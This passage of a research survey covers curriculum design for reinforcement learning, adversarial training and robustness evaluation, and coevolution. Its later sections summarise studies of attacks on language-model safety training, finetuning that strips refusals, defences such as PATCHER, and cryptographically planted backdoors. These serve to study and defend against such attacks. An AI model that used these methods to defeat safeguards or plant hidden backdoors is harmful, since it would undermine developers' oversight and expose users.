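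Maximum Monte Carlo had no correlation with learnability and a slight positive one with the success rate, although true regret falls as the success rate rises. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but its values were so scattered that many levels the robot had already mastered scored highly. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is the robot's value estimates, since it sees little of the map and can't judge well how an attempt will end.

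This analysis covers one policy in one environment, but the levels that PLR and ACCEL stored in their buffers during training fit the same pattern. The learner's median success rate on those levels was between 95 and 100 per cent, and their average learnability was 0.01 or 0.02, out of a possible 0.25. Much of the training therefore used levels from which the learner had almost nothing left to learn.

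### Sampling for Learnability

Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), measures success rates directly. With its default settings, it repeats these steps:

1. Draw 5,000 random levels.
2. Run the current policy on each for 2,000 time steps, without training, and record the success rate p.
3. Keep the 1,000 levels with the highest p(1 − p).
4. Train for 50 updates. Half the levels in each update come from the 1,000, and half are new random levels.

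The levels that SFL kept had an average learnability of 0.22. Steps 1 and 2 need a lot of extra simulation, which is practical when a graphics processor can run thousands of levels at once. On the single-robot task, a full SFL run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL and 84 for robust PLR. On a slower simulator, the extra attempts could take more time than they are worth.

### Testing each learner on its own worst levels

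Earlier work mostly tested learners on a few hand-designed mazes. The choice of mazes is arbitrary, and a learner may do well on all of them but fail elsewhere. Rutherford and colleagues instead sampled 10,000 random solvable levels and gave each learner ten attempts at every one. They then reran each learner on the α per cent of levels where it did worst (100 levels when α is 1) and reported its average success rate in that second run.

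The second run removes the effect of bad luck. Suppose a learner had a true success rate of 90 per cent on every level. By chance, it would still fail at least four of its ten attempts on more than 100 of the 10,000 levels, so its measured success rate on the worst 1 per cent would be below 60 per cent. In a second run on those same levels, its success rate would be about 90 per cent.

This is a stricter test than a fixed set of mazes because it searches for each learner's weak points, but it searches only among randomly sampled levels. A kind of level that turns up once in a million draws has about a 1 per cent chance of being in the sample. The test levels also come from the same random generator as SFL's training levels, so a good score is weak evidence of performance on new kinds of level.

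The researchers compared the methods in single-robot JaxNav, four-robot JaxNav, the standard grid mazes, and XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and goals vary between levels. In single-robot JaxNav, all the methods had similar averages over the whole sample, but SFL did better on the worst levels over a wide range of α. In the standard grid mazes, most methods tied on the hand-made mazes, and SFL was clearly ahead on the worst sampled ones. SFL also did best in four-robot JaxNav and in XLand-Minigrid, where ACCEL could not be used because the levels came from a fixed database. The four-robot comparison gave every method the same number of updates, not the same computing time, and an SFL run took about 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL.

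Part of SFL's advantage comes from discarding levels that the learner always or never solves. When the researchers gave equal scores to all the levels in between, SFL still beat the regret methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, but by less. Moving the peak of the score from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 worked slightly better in JaxNav, while moving it to 0.99 worked badly. The exact formula therefore matters less than the derivation might suggest, as long as it doesn't favour levels the learner has nearly mastered.

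Mitsides and colleagues cite these findings as their reason for using learnability in *Dreaming in Code*, and similar rules now appear in the training of language models. Liu and Chen (2026) still use one of the older estimates, positive value loss, in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*. Their method arranges levels in a graph from easier to harder, lets the learner move on only once it has mastered a level, and uses positive value loss to decide which parts of the graph need more practice. They report better robustness than domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL, but they did not compare their method with SFL.

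### The reply from the regret side

*No Regrets* criticises estimates of regret, but its own results support using regret where it can be calculated. In single-robot JaxNav, the researchers ran SFL's procedure with the score 1 − p and admitted only solvable levels, which makes the score close to true regret. This score did as well as learnability on both the worst levels and the hand-made ones. Without that filter, it did badly because it chose impossible levels. A defender of regret can conclude that the field needs better estimates, such as the one Mead and colleagues later proposed, rather than a different goal.

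Learnability also requires that each attempt either succeeds or fails. Many tasks, such as walking as far as possible, have no clear point at which an attempt succeeds. Monette and colleagues note that p(1 − p) is the variance of a return that can only be 0 or 1, and Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the return in other tasks. But returns can also vary because of luck, so a level with large random rewards would score highly however well the learner plays.

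A similar problem arises even when the only outcomes are success and failure. In the two identical-looking T-shaped mazes, the learner can only guess, so it succeeds half the time. Both mazes get the maximum learnability score of 0.25, although practice can't improve the learner's success rate. Switching from regret to learnability therefore doesn't solve regret stagnation here.

The most serious objection is that learnability has no worst-case guarantee. Suppose a learner always solves the easy levels and never solves a hard but solvable one. Learnability is zero on all of them, so the generator is no more likely to choose the level the learner fails, whereas exact regret would be highest on that level. However, the usual estimates of regret also give that level a score of zero, at least when the only reward comes at the goal. In practice, neither method favors the hard level until training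 on other levels enables the learner to solve it sometimes, so regret's theoretical advantage is mostly lost.

A generator could also measure improvement instead of predicting it. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) test the learner on a fixed set of levels before and after each round of training. The generator's reward is the total gain across those levels, minus a penalty if the gains are uneven. This reward doesn't require outcomes to be classed as success or failure, and it includes the benefit of practice on one level for performance on others. But each reward requires a full round of training, so the researchers train a second model to produce synthetic data on how learners change.

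### When the learner stops improving

All these arguments hold only if the learner can still benefit from a well-chosen level. Two recent studies tested this in Kinetix, a large collection of randomly generated two-dimensional physics puzzles. Its small, medium and large versions differ in how many shapes, joints and thrusters a puzzle may contain.

*Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) examined the learner's network while PLR chose its levels over 2 billion steps. The network's weights kept growing. In the large version of the network, value estimates became worse at ranking attempts by how well they turned out, and internal responses to different situations became more alike. Meanwhile, PLR kept giving high priority to levels with low learnability that the learner rarely solved. PLR scores levels using the learner's value estimates, so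 a weakening learner can distort its own curriculum in this way.

The researchers then kept the same curriculum rule and changed how the network learned. *Weight clipping* limits the size of the network's weights. *Categorical value prediction* has the network assign probabilities to a set of ranges for the return instead of predicting a single number, which makes training less sensitive to large errors. Together, the two changes raised performance in all three versions of Kinetix. When the researchers extended training on the small version to 5 billion steps, the ordinary learner's return fell, while the modified learner's kept rising. Weight clipping probably accounts for most of the improvement, because in the large version it did about as well alone as with categorical prediction, which helped only modestly by itself.

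The same changes improved results under SFL, ACCEL and domain randomisation. Domain randomisation doesn't adapt to the learner, so adaptive curricula can't be the only cause of the decline. Obando-Ceron and colleagues don't claim to have shown that adaptive curricula cause it. They also don't claim that growing weights or any other single symptom explains it. Their experiments cover only Kinetix and one learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

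*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) explains a similar decline differently. PPO collects a batch of attempts and makes many small updates based on it before collecting another. If the policy changes too much in response to one batch, it fits the noise in that batch and jumps back and forth around a good solution without settling.

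One test of this used simulated robots with 512 different body shapes. Restricting how far the policy could change per batch made a learner that had stopped improving start to improve again at once, and it ended up as good as one trained with the restriction from the start. These learners, at least, had not permanently lost the ability to learn. Performance dropped back when the restriction was relaxed.

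Collecting more attempts in parallel makes each batch more reliable, and in PPO it reduces how far the policy moves for a given amount of experience. In Kinetix, SFL with the usual 2,048 parallel environments stopped improving within 10 billion steps and then got worse. With more than a million environments, spread over 128 GPUs, it kept improving for up to a trillion steps. About 65,000 environments were enough for the small version. The larger runs also screened more levels for learnability, but a separate test showed that extra screening alone didn't prevent the decline.

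Obando-Ceron and colleagues found little benefit in going from 2,048 to 4,096 environments with PLR on the small version. This doesn't contradict the other result, because their runs were about 500 times shorter than the longest SFL run, and Beukman and colleagues found that longer training needs smaller, more reliable updates. Weight clipping and categorical prediction together also helped with only 128 environments, so the combination is the more practical remedy for anyone without a large cluster. In both studies, changing how the learner was trained raised performance under the same rule for choosing levels, so a plateau under SFL or PLR doesn't by itself show that the method has run out of useful levels.

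## The case that robustness extends only as far as the attacker's search

When a generator overlooks a weakness, the learner misses some useful practice, and an attacker can exploit the same weakness. A test on random levels, such as the one Rutherford and colleagues used, can miss a rare flaw that an attacker, who doesn't have to sample at random, could find. Many researchers who study attacks therefore argue that adversarial training protects a learner only against attackers who search no better than the one it trained against.

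Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, networks that give each picture a label such as "horse". An *adversarial example* is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that the network mislabels it. *Adversarial training* searches for such pictures during training and teaches the network their correct labels.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, likened adversarial training to picking out the hard cases from all the slightly noisy versions of a picture. They tested networks on handwritten digits altered to fool them. An ordinary network mislabelled 89.4 per cent of these digits, and networks trained on digits with random noise mislabelled 86 to 90 per cent. Adversarial training reduced the figure to 17.9 per cent.

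### A search inside a training loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, and δ a change to the picture from the permitted set S. L is the loss, which rises as the network gives the correct label a lower probability, and E is the average over pictures. The inner search looks for the change that raises the loss most, and the outer one adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. S usually lets each colour value change by at most a fixed amount, ε.

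The attacker moves second and knows the weights. If the maximum loss over S is low, no attacker can do harm within S, however much computation they have. But a low loss after the inner search guarantees this only if the search has found the true maximum.

### Where the search is exact

For a linear classifier it always does. Such a classifier multiplies each input value x_i by a weight w_i, adds up the results with a constant b, and answers +1 if the total is positive and −1 otherwise. For an input whose correct label is y, the *margin* is y(wᵀx + b), which is positive when the answer is right. Changing x_i by at most ε can lower the margin by at most ε|w_i|. The limits apply to each value separately, so an attacker can do the worst to all of them at once:

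min_δ y(wᵀ(x + δ) + b) = y(wᵀx + b) − ε Σ_i |w_i|

With weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 and an ε of 0.1, the worst loss of margin is exactly 0.1, so no attack within ε can change the classification of an input with a margin of 0.15. An input with a margin of 0.08 can be misclassified, and the formula also gives the attack, which moves each value by ε in the direction that lowers the margin.

The formula also explains why random noise is such poor training against an attacker. A handwritten digit in the standard MNIST collection has 784 pixels. If every weight has the same size m, the worst change lowers the margin by 784εm. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the margin by only about √784 εm, or 28εm. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that told threes from sevens with a 1.6 per cent error rate. When they changed each pixel by a quarter of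 its range in the worst direction, the error rate rose to 99 per cent.

A developer can train a linear classifier against the worst case without any search, by subtracting ε Σ|w_i| from every margin. But linear classifiers are too simple to classify most images well, and in a deep network the effect of changing one pixel depends on the other pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for an attacker to rely on the slope of the loss at the original picture. Their *fast gradient sign method* uses that slope to calculate whether raising each pixel would raise the loss, then moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises it. The method often succeeds, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the network's behaviour changes more often along the direction of this attack than along a random one, which contradicts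 the assumption of near-linearity. The slope at the original picture may therefore be a poor guide to the loss a full ε away.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues took smaller steps and recalculated the slope after each. This is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, colour values run from 0 to 255 and ε was 8. During training, the search went as follows:

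1. Change every colour value by a random amount between −8 and 8.
2. Calculate, for each value, whether raising it would raise the loss.
3. Move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than 8 from the original, bring it back to the limit. (This is the "projection".)
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been seven moves, then train the network on the result with the original label.

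A value that was originally 100 might start at 105, move to 107, then to 109, and come back to 108.

Danskin's theorem justifies the last step. If the search finds the worst case and the loss changes smoothly, training on that picture lowers the worst-case loss for small enough updates. Neither condition strictly holds in these networks, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily during training.

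PGD can stop at a change to a picture that is more damaging than any nearby change but not the most damaging overall. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at many different changes, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients, but acknowledged that isolated, much more damaging changes might still exist.

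They then attacked their MNIST network with longer searches. It had trained against 40 steps from a single start:

| Steps | Random starts | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The last search takes 50 times as many steps as the first and lowers accuracy by only 4 points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.3 per cent on unaltered pictures, 50.0 per cent against the seven-step search used in training, and 45.8 per cent against a 20-step search.

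When ε was large, by contrast, networks trained against the one-step shortcut learned to handle only the narrow set of pictures it produces and had no resistance to PGD. So the search used in training doesn't strictly limit robustness. A network trained against a search that gets close to the true worst case can withstand much longer searches, but one trained against a poor search may learn to defeat only that search. Accuracy against the training attack doesn't distinguish the two cases.

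### Defences that hid their failures

Many defences published around this time looked better than adversarial training but turned out to be much worse. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explained how this could happen in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The true adversarial risk is the average loss when the attacker always finds the worst permitted change. Researchers usually can't calculate it, so they report the average loss under a particular attack, which can't be higher. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the two the network's *obscurity* to that attack. A defence can improve its score by reducing the true risk or by increasing its obscurity.

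They attacked several defences with a method that needs no slopes. It compares the network's output at pairs of nearby points and moves the picture accordingly. They compared the accuracy under the kind of attack in each original paper with the accuracy under a stronger attack:

| Defence | Original kind of attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up CIFAR-10 pictures with a generative model | 75% | Below 10% |
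| Removing noise from larger photographs | 75% | 0% |
| Random changes to larger photographs | 36% | Below 1% |
| Adversarial training with PGD on CIFAR-10 | 47% | Just below 47% |

At almost the same time, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that had just been accepted at ICLR, a leading conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven worked by making the slopes useless to an attacker. The researchers substituted a smooth approximation for operations with no useful slope, such as rounding, and averaged over the randomness that some defences added. Other defences passed the picture through so many stages of calculation that the slopes vanished or exploded, and for these the researchers rewrote the calculation. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part,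 while staying within the limits each paper had set for attackers.

Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not rely on this effect. Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy at 47 per cent and did not invalidate its original claims. This is the strongest point in its favour, because they were trying to break it and had broken most of the other defences.

They also listed five warning signs of useless slopes. For example, an attack that takes many steps does worse than one that takes a single step, or an attacker allowed unlimited changes sometimes fails. Others began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list misses some cases, particularly among defences that add random noise inside the network.

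Researchers now expect an *adaptive evaluation*, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. This is difficult to do well. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observed that most papers proposing defences had quickly been shown to be wrong. Athalye and colleagues point to an asymmetry behind this record, which is that an attacker has to find only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

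### How far image robustness has come

Image robustness has still improved. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74 per cent on CIFAR-10 with the same limit of 8, up from an earlier best of 71 per cent. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that tends to be slightly harder than PGD alone, so the rise from Mądry and colleagues' 45.8 per cent doesn't come from an easier test. But 74 per cent is an upper limit on the network's true robustness, since a better search could only lower it.

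The improvement was expensive. Searching for a ten-step attack on every picture makes each training update about nine times as costly, and the best network trained on 300 million synthetic pictures. To estimate what further spending would buy, Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula. For perfect synthetic pictures it is

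L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters on the right are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E remains. The fit implies that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 per cent, and that getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations. Their own best network took a little over 10^21.

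Extrapolating across nine orders of magnitude is a weak basis for a precise ceiling, but a small study with human participants gave the figure some support. People also matched the official labels on only about 90 per cent of the attacked pictures, because the attack had sometimes altered a picture so much that its label no longer fitted. In one case, people no longer agreed that the picture showed a horse. The permitted set S therefore includes some pictures whose official label is wrong, and a network that classified them as people do would lose points.

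### Bounds that hold against every attacker

A *certified bound* replaces the search with a proof. The linear formula is one example. For deep networks, a program can calculate limits on what each layer could output for any permitted input.

Suppose a small network has one input x and two intermediate values, h₁ = max(x, 0) and h₂ = max(x − 0.2, 0), and its margin is h₁ − h₂. If x is 0.5 and ε is 0.05, the attacker can choose any input from 0.45 to 0.55. Over that range, h₁ is at least 0.45 and h₂ is at most 0.35, so the margin is at least 0.1. The attacker therefore cannot change the network's answer, however many inputs it tries.

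When ε is 0.15, h₁ is at least 0.35 and h₂ is at most 0.45, so the program can guarantee only that the margin is at least −0.1, and it can't certify the answer. But the true margin is 0.2 for every permitted x, because h₁ and h₂ rise and fall together. The program's bounds allow h₁ to be at its lowest while h₂ is at its highest, which can't happen. This looseness in the bounds can grow from layer to layer.

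Certificates can underestimate a network's accuracy under attack, while searches for attacks can overestimate it. If a search fools a network on 40 of 100 pictures and a program certifies 35, the network's true accuracy under attack is between 35 and 60 per cent. Tighter proofs raise the lower figure and better attacks reduce the upper one. Uesato and colleagues describe training methods that keep the underestimate small, so that the program can certify more pictures. Exact verification removes the underestimate, but can take impractically long for a large network.

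A certificate still covers only the set of changes it specifies. A proof about small changes to each pixel does not cover an attacker who rotates the picture or sticks a label on the object in it. Many tasks, such as judging whether a sentence describes an injury, also have no obvious equivalent of ε, the limit on how much each pixel can change.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

When neither an exact search nor a proof is available, researchers can measure how much work it takes to find a failure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this by having people look for failures. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the system they tested, in which a language model continues a short story and a classifier is meant to reject any continuation that injures a character. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

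After initial training, the researchers ran three rounds of attack and retraining. Contractors first wrote failures by hand, then a language model paraphrased them, and finally contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers then timed contractors who attacked the classifier from before these rounds and the one from after them:

| | Before | After |
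|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time attackers needed to find a failure, with or without the tool. Later failures also tended to be milder, with injuries that the text implied rather than described. On ordinary story continuations, however, the classifiers with and without adversarial training each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, so a test on random examples would have shown no benefit from the extra training.

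A better tool undid most of the gain. An attacker using it against the final classifier needed only 6 minutes more than an attacker without it had needed against the original. The final classifier had also trained on failures found with that tool, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would resist a new one. Doubling the time an attack takes may deter someone with little to gain, but it falls far short of what Ziegler and colleagues wanted, which was to avoid even a single catastrophic failure.

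For language models in general, attackers' costs vary so much that a plain success rate can be misleading. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, plotted the share of successful attacks on a model's safety training against the computation the attacker had spent. They then read off the computation at which half of the attacks succeeded. They applied three automated methods of very different cost to one model with 8 billion weights, after each stage of its training. The figures are in trillions of arithmetic operations:

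| Training stage | Most expensive method | Cheapest method |
|---|---|---|
| Before any safety training | 59 | 9 |
| Imitating good answers | Not reached | 52 |
| Learning from preferences between answers | 521 | 41 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 504 | 26 |

The model was hardest to attack after the second stage, but developers normally release the version from the last stage. Later training for other purposes can apparently weaken the protection. An attacker would also choose the easiest method, so the large numbers in the middle column matter less than they seem.

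In another family of models, the most compute-intensive method needed 20 times as much compute against a model with 7 billion weights as against one with half a billion. Much of that increase comes from running a model 14 times as large, not from extra resistance. All these curves stop at ten attempts, and another language model judged which attacks had succeeded. The attacks were also not designed around the particular model, which can matter a great deal. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences for language models more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original papers had reported almost no failures, a pattern that seems to repeat the history of image defences.

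### Training against a stronger attacker

If protection depends on the search used in training, training against a stronger search should protect better. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests this for language models whose weights anyone can download. The attacker changes the weights instead of the input, by training the model further on harmful material until it stops refusing harmful requests.

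The defence, PATCHER, simulates the attacker's further training for a number of steps and records how far each weight moves. It then trains the model to keep refusing both at its current weights and with those movements added. Simulating the attack from scratch for every update would take too much compute, so PATCHER reuses the same movements for up to 1,000 updates. The experiments used a model with 1.5 billion weights, and the real attack that followed lasted 2,000 steps.

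Simulating only 50 attack steps gave weak protection. Protection improved quickly as the number rose to 300, after which further steps helped less and less. The protection from the longer simulated attack carried over to an attack several times as long, much as it did with PGD training for images.

PATCHER's benefit also depended on the kind of attack. When the attacker used material from the same source as the simulation, the model answered 56 per cent of harmful requests on one benchmark with ordinary safety training and 18 per cent with PATCHER. With material from an unfamiliar source, the figures were 76 and 71 per cent. On two other benchmarks, PATCHER weakened the unfamiliar attack more, but its advantage was still smaller than against the familiar one. More steps strengthen the simulated attacker only within the range of attacks it represents, which may be why their benefit tailed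 off.

### Spending computation when the attack comes

A defender can also spend more computation when the system is in use. Go programs can search longer before each move, and some language models can reason at length before answering. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning made many text attacks less successful but helped much less against altered images. Even at the highest reported level of reasoning, 39 per cent of image attacks succeeded, down from 46 per cent.

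In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that extra computation helps a model follow its instructions, including an instruction to resist manipulation, but only if the model can still make sense of the altered input. They predict that the benefit grows as the elements of an attacked input come closer to what the model saw in training. Adversarial training brings them closer, and so does limiting the attacker to smaller changes.

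They tested three versions of a model that answers questions about pictures. One had no adversarial training, one had a light dose in the part that processes images, and one had it throughout. The prompt told the model to trust an accompanying text, a correct description of the picture, if the two conflicted. The researchers added computation in the crudest possible way, by repeating the description while giving the instruction only once. They then counted the PGD steps that an attacker needed to force a chosen wrong answer:

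| Adversarial training | Limit on changes (of 255) | No instruction or description | Description once | Description five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Light | 64 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Throughout | 64 | 25 | 51 | 63 |
| None | 16 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Light | 16 | 19 | 25 | 27 |

At the smaller limit, the attack never succeeded within 100 steps against the model with adversarial training throughout. As predicted, repetition helped the best-trained model most, and it helped the lightly trained model more when the limit was smaller. But each figure averages only 12 combinations of picture and question, which varied widely in their results. A change of 64 is also a quarter of the full range and plainly visible. To make the best-trained model call a football a cube, the attack had to make the ball look like a cube, so some of the attacker's extra effort went into changing the right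 answer.

In a second experiment, the models classified 200 photographs that other researchers had altered to fool several other models. Reasoning in words before answering raised accuracy from 62 to 73 per cent for the best-trained version and from 56 to 65.5 per cent for the lightly trained one. For the version without adversarial training, the rise from 38 to 44.5 per cent missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Missing that threshold doesn't establish that its 6.5-point gain was really smaller than the lightly trained version's 9.5-point gain, especially with so few pictures. Better evidence comes from a larger reasoning model, which gained little from thousands of extra words of reasoning until the researchers had adversarially trained its image component.

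Inference-time computation thus supplements adversarial training rather than replacing it, and it has its own risks. McDonald and colleagues mention other work in which longer reasoning gave attackers more to exploit when they could see the reasoning or when the model could act on its own.

### Robust classifiers that nobody can learn efficiently

So far, better searches and more computation have always helped the defender somewhat, but two results in theoretical computer science describe cases where they would not.

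In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) proved that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a fairly small number of examples contains enough information to find one. But the procedure in their proof may take exponential time. They also constructed a task with many input dimensions in which a robust classifier exists and a simple linear classifier does well on unaltered inputs, yet no efficient algorithm of a certain kind can learn a robust classifier.

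A task can be easy to learn but hard to learn robustly if its inputs contain two clues to the label. The first is easy to find, but a small change to the input can erase it. The second survives such changes, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from noise. An ordinary learner uses the first clue and scores well until someone attacks it. Adversarial training can reveal that this clue is unreliable, but it can't make the second any easier to find.

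The proof covers algorithms that learn only from approximate averages over the data. Many common methods can work this way, including versions of gradient descent. Bubeck, Price, Razenshteyn and Lee later removed this restriction, relying instead on a standard cryptographic assumption.

Both papers concern tasks that the researchers designed to be hard, and neither shows that recognising horses or refusing harmful requests is such a task. The rise from about 46 to 74 per cent on CIFAR-10 shows that ordinary training hadn't reached any barrier of this kind at 46 per cent. The results do show that a robust classifier can exist without a practical training method that will find it, so people's ability to recognise altered pictures proves only that such a classifier is possible.

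### Flaws that no efficient search can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer. The company plants a hidden flaw and keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any input to get the answer it wants. The classifier seems normal to anyone without the key.

They gave two constructions. The first can add a flaw to any classifier by using digital signatures, a cryptographic method for proving who wrote a message. The classifier behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. Someone who can query the classifier but not look inside it has no feasible way to find even one input on which it differs from the original. But someone who read the program might notice the part that checks signatures.

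The second construction withstands inspection of the whole network and its training data. It applies to simple networks in which the first layer is random and only the last layer is trained. The company draws the first layer's weights from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. If a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish these weights from honestly drawn ones.

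This also limits certificates. Suppose no efficient test can distinguish a robust classifier from a flawed one that an attacker with the key can fool on every input. A sound certification procedure must reject the flawed classifier. If the procedure is also efficient, it must reject the robust one too, because accepting it would distinguish the two.

The argument requires secure cryptography, which would not exist in the worlds Impagliazzo called Heuristica and Pessiland. It also requires someone to plant the flaw on purpose. Goldwasser and colleagues did not show that honest training produces such flaws by accident, and researchers found the flaws in the failed image defences of 2018 soon after publication. But a customer who can't trust whoever trained the network can't rule out a planted flaw, however much adversarial testing they do on the finished product. Someone who controls the training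 can at least make sure that the weights meant to be random really are.

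## Whether competing learners progress or go in circles

When a developer trains an image classifier against attacks, the permitted changes to the images stay fixed, so higher accuracy against the same search for attacks is a real gain. But if two learners train against each other, the opponent also changes, and a learner can lose an old skill while learning to counter a new threat. The arguments that such training can produce unexploitable play or endless growth in complexity both assume that learners keep their gains.

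Sceptics expect competing learners to go in circles instead. Much of their evidence comes from *coevolution*, in which two populations evolve while each serves as the other's test, as in Hillis's sorting experiment. Simione and Nolfi (2019) wrote that such experiments had not yet shown long-term progress against opponents in general. Most often, populations repeatedly abandoned strategies and later rediscovered similar ones.

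### Number games

In most games it is hard to tell whether a population is really improving. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, therefore used games in which each player is just a pair of numbers, and higher numbers are better. In their intransitive game, only the number on which the two players are closer counts, and the player with the higher value wins. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, give this example of a cycle:

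- (0, 0) beats (−1, 2). The players are closer on the first number, and 0 is higher than −1.
- (−1, 2) beats (2, 1). They are closer on the second number, and 2 is higher than 1.
- (2, 1) beats (0, 0). They are closer on the second number again, and 1 is higher than 0.

Suppose (−1, 2) replaces (2, 1), and (0, 0) then replaces (−1, 2). Each newcomer beats the player it replaces, but the sum of the player's two numbers falls from 3 to 1 to 0. If (2, 1) then replaces (0, 0), the population is back where it started.

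Another failure is disengagement. In a simpler number game, the player with the higher total wins. If learners with totals of 3, 4 and 5 face opponents with totals of 20 or more, they all lose every game, so selection can't favour the learner with 5 over the learner with 3. The learners' totals then drift at random until one is high enough to beat an opponent.

A population can also specialise and forget. In the intransitive game, consider the sequence (2, 1), (−1, 2), (−4, 3), (−7, 4). Each player beats all the earlier ones because the second number always decides the game, while the first number falls from 2 to −7. A newcomer at (−6, 0) loses to the first three players but beats the last, because it is closer to that player on the first number, which therefore decides their game.

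These examples show what can happen, but not how often it does. Funes and Pujals studied a program that repeatedly makes a small random change to a single player and keeps the new version if it beats the old one. In the intransitive game, half of the winning changes raise both numbers. The other half raise one number and lower the other by more, but they lower the total by less than the first half raise it. If changes are at most 1 in length, the average winning change raises each number by about 0.12, so the program makes steady progress despite the cycles.

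Under other rules the same program does worse. If the winning changes balance out in every direction, it wanders at random. Funes and Pujals proved for a class of these games that generating more candidates per step doesn't help. Some deceptive rules lead the program towards players that lose to their own ancestors. Even in the intransitive game, if the numbers have upper limits, the program never settles on the best player, because the changes that would take it there become rarer as it gets close. The proofs cover only games with two numbers and the same rule everywhere, but they show that training won't necessarily go in circles just because a game contains cycles.

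### Why the win rate doesn't reveal progress

A learner that always plays its latest copy wins about half its games, however good it gets. Against a separate opponent, its win rate can rise because it has improved or because the opponent has got worse. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call charts of success against current opponents "effectively meaningless", because each generation is scored against different opponents.

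Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a better test in 1995. After a run, the best player of each generation plays the best opponents from its own and every earlier generation, and a grid of shaded cells shows the results. If the players have progressed steadily, they beat older opponents by wider margins, and the shading changes smoothly. Regular cycling produces diagonal bands. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player that has just switched to rock beats opponents that recently played scissors but loses to older opponents that played paper.

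Cartlidge and Bullock found the bands in a simulation of rock-paper-scissors with two populations of 20 players, where a full cycle took about 40 generations. But none of the 22 published grids they found had regular bands. Of these, 8 showed progress, 4 showed no progress, and 10 had an irregular tartan pattern. They showed that irregular cycling and random drift can both produce tartan, so a tartan grid doesn't establish which one happened.

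The grids also include only the best player of each generation. Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, argue that this can hide disengagement and forgetting in the rest of the population. They compare whole populations instead. With 100 generations and two populations of 50, this takes 25 million games, compared with about 20,000 for Cliff and Miller's approach. Sampling every tenth generation reduces the 25 million to 250,000.

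A player that beats every ancestor may still not be better in general, as (−7, 4) showed. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), which Nolfi co-wrote, distinguishes *local progress* (against current opponents), *historical progress* (against earlier opponents) and *global progress* (against all possible opponents). Researchers can't test a learner against every possible opponent, but they can estimate global progress by testing it against opponents from independent runs, which it has never met.

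### Halls of fame and archives of tests

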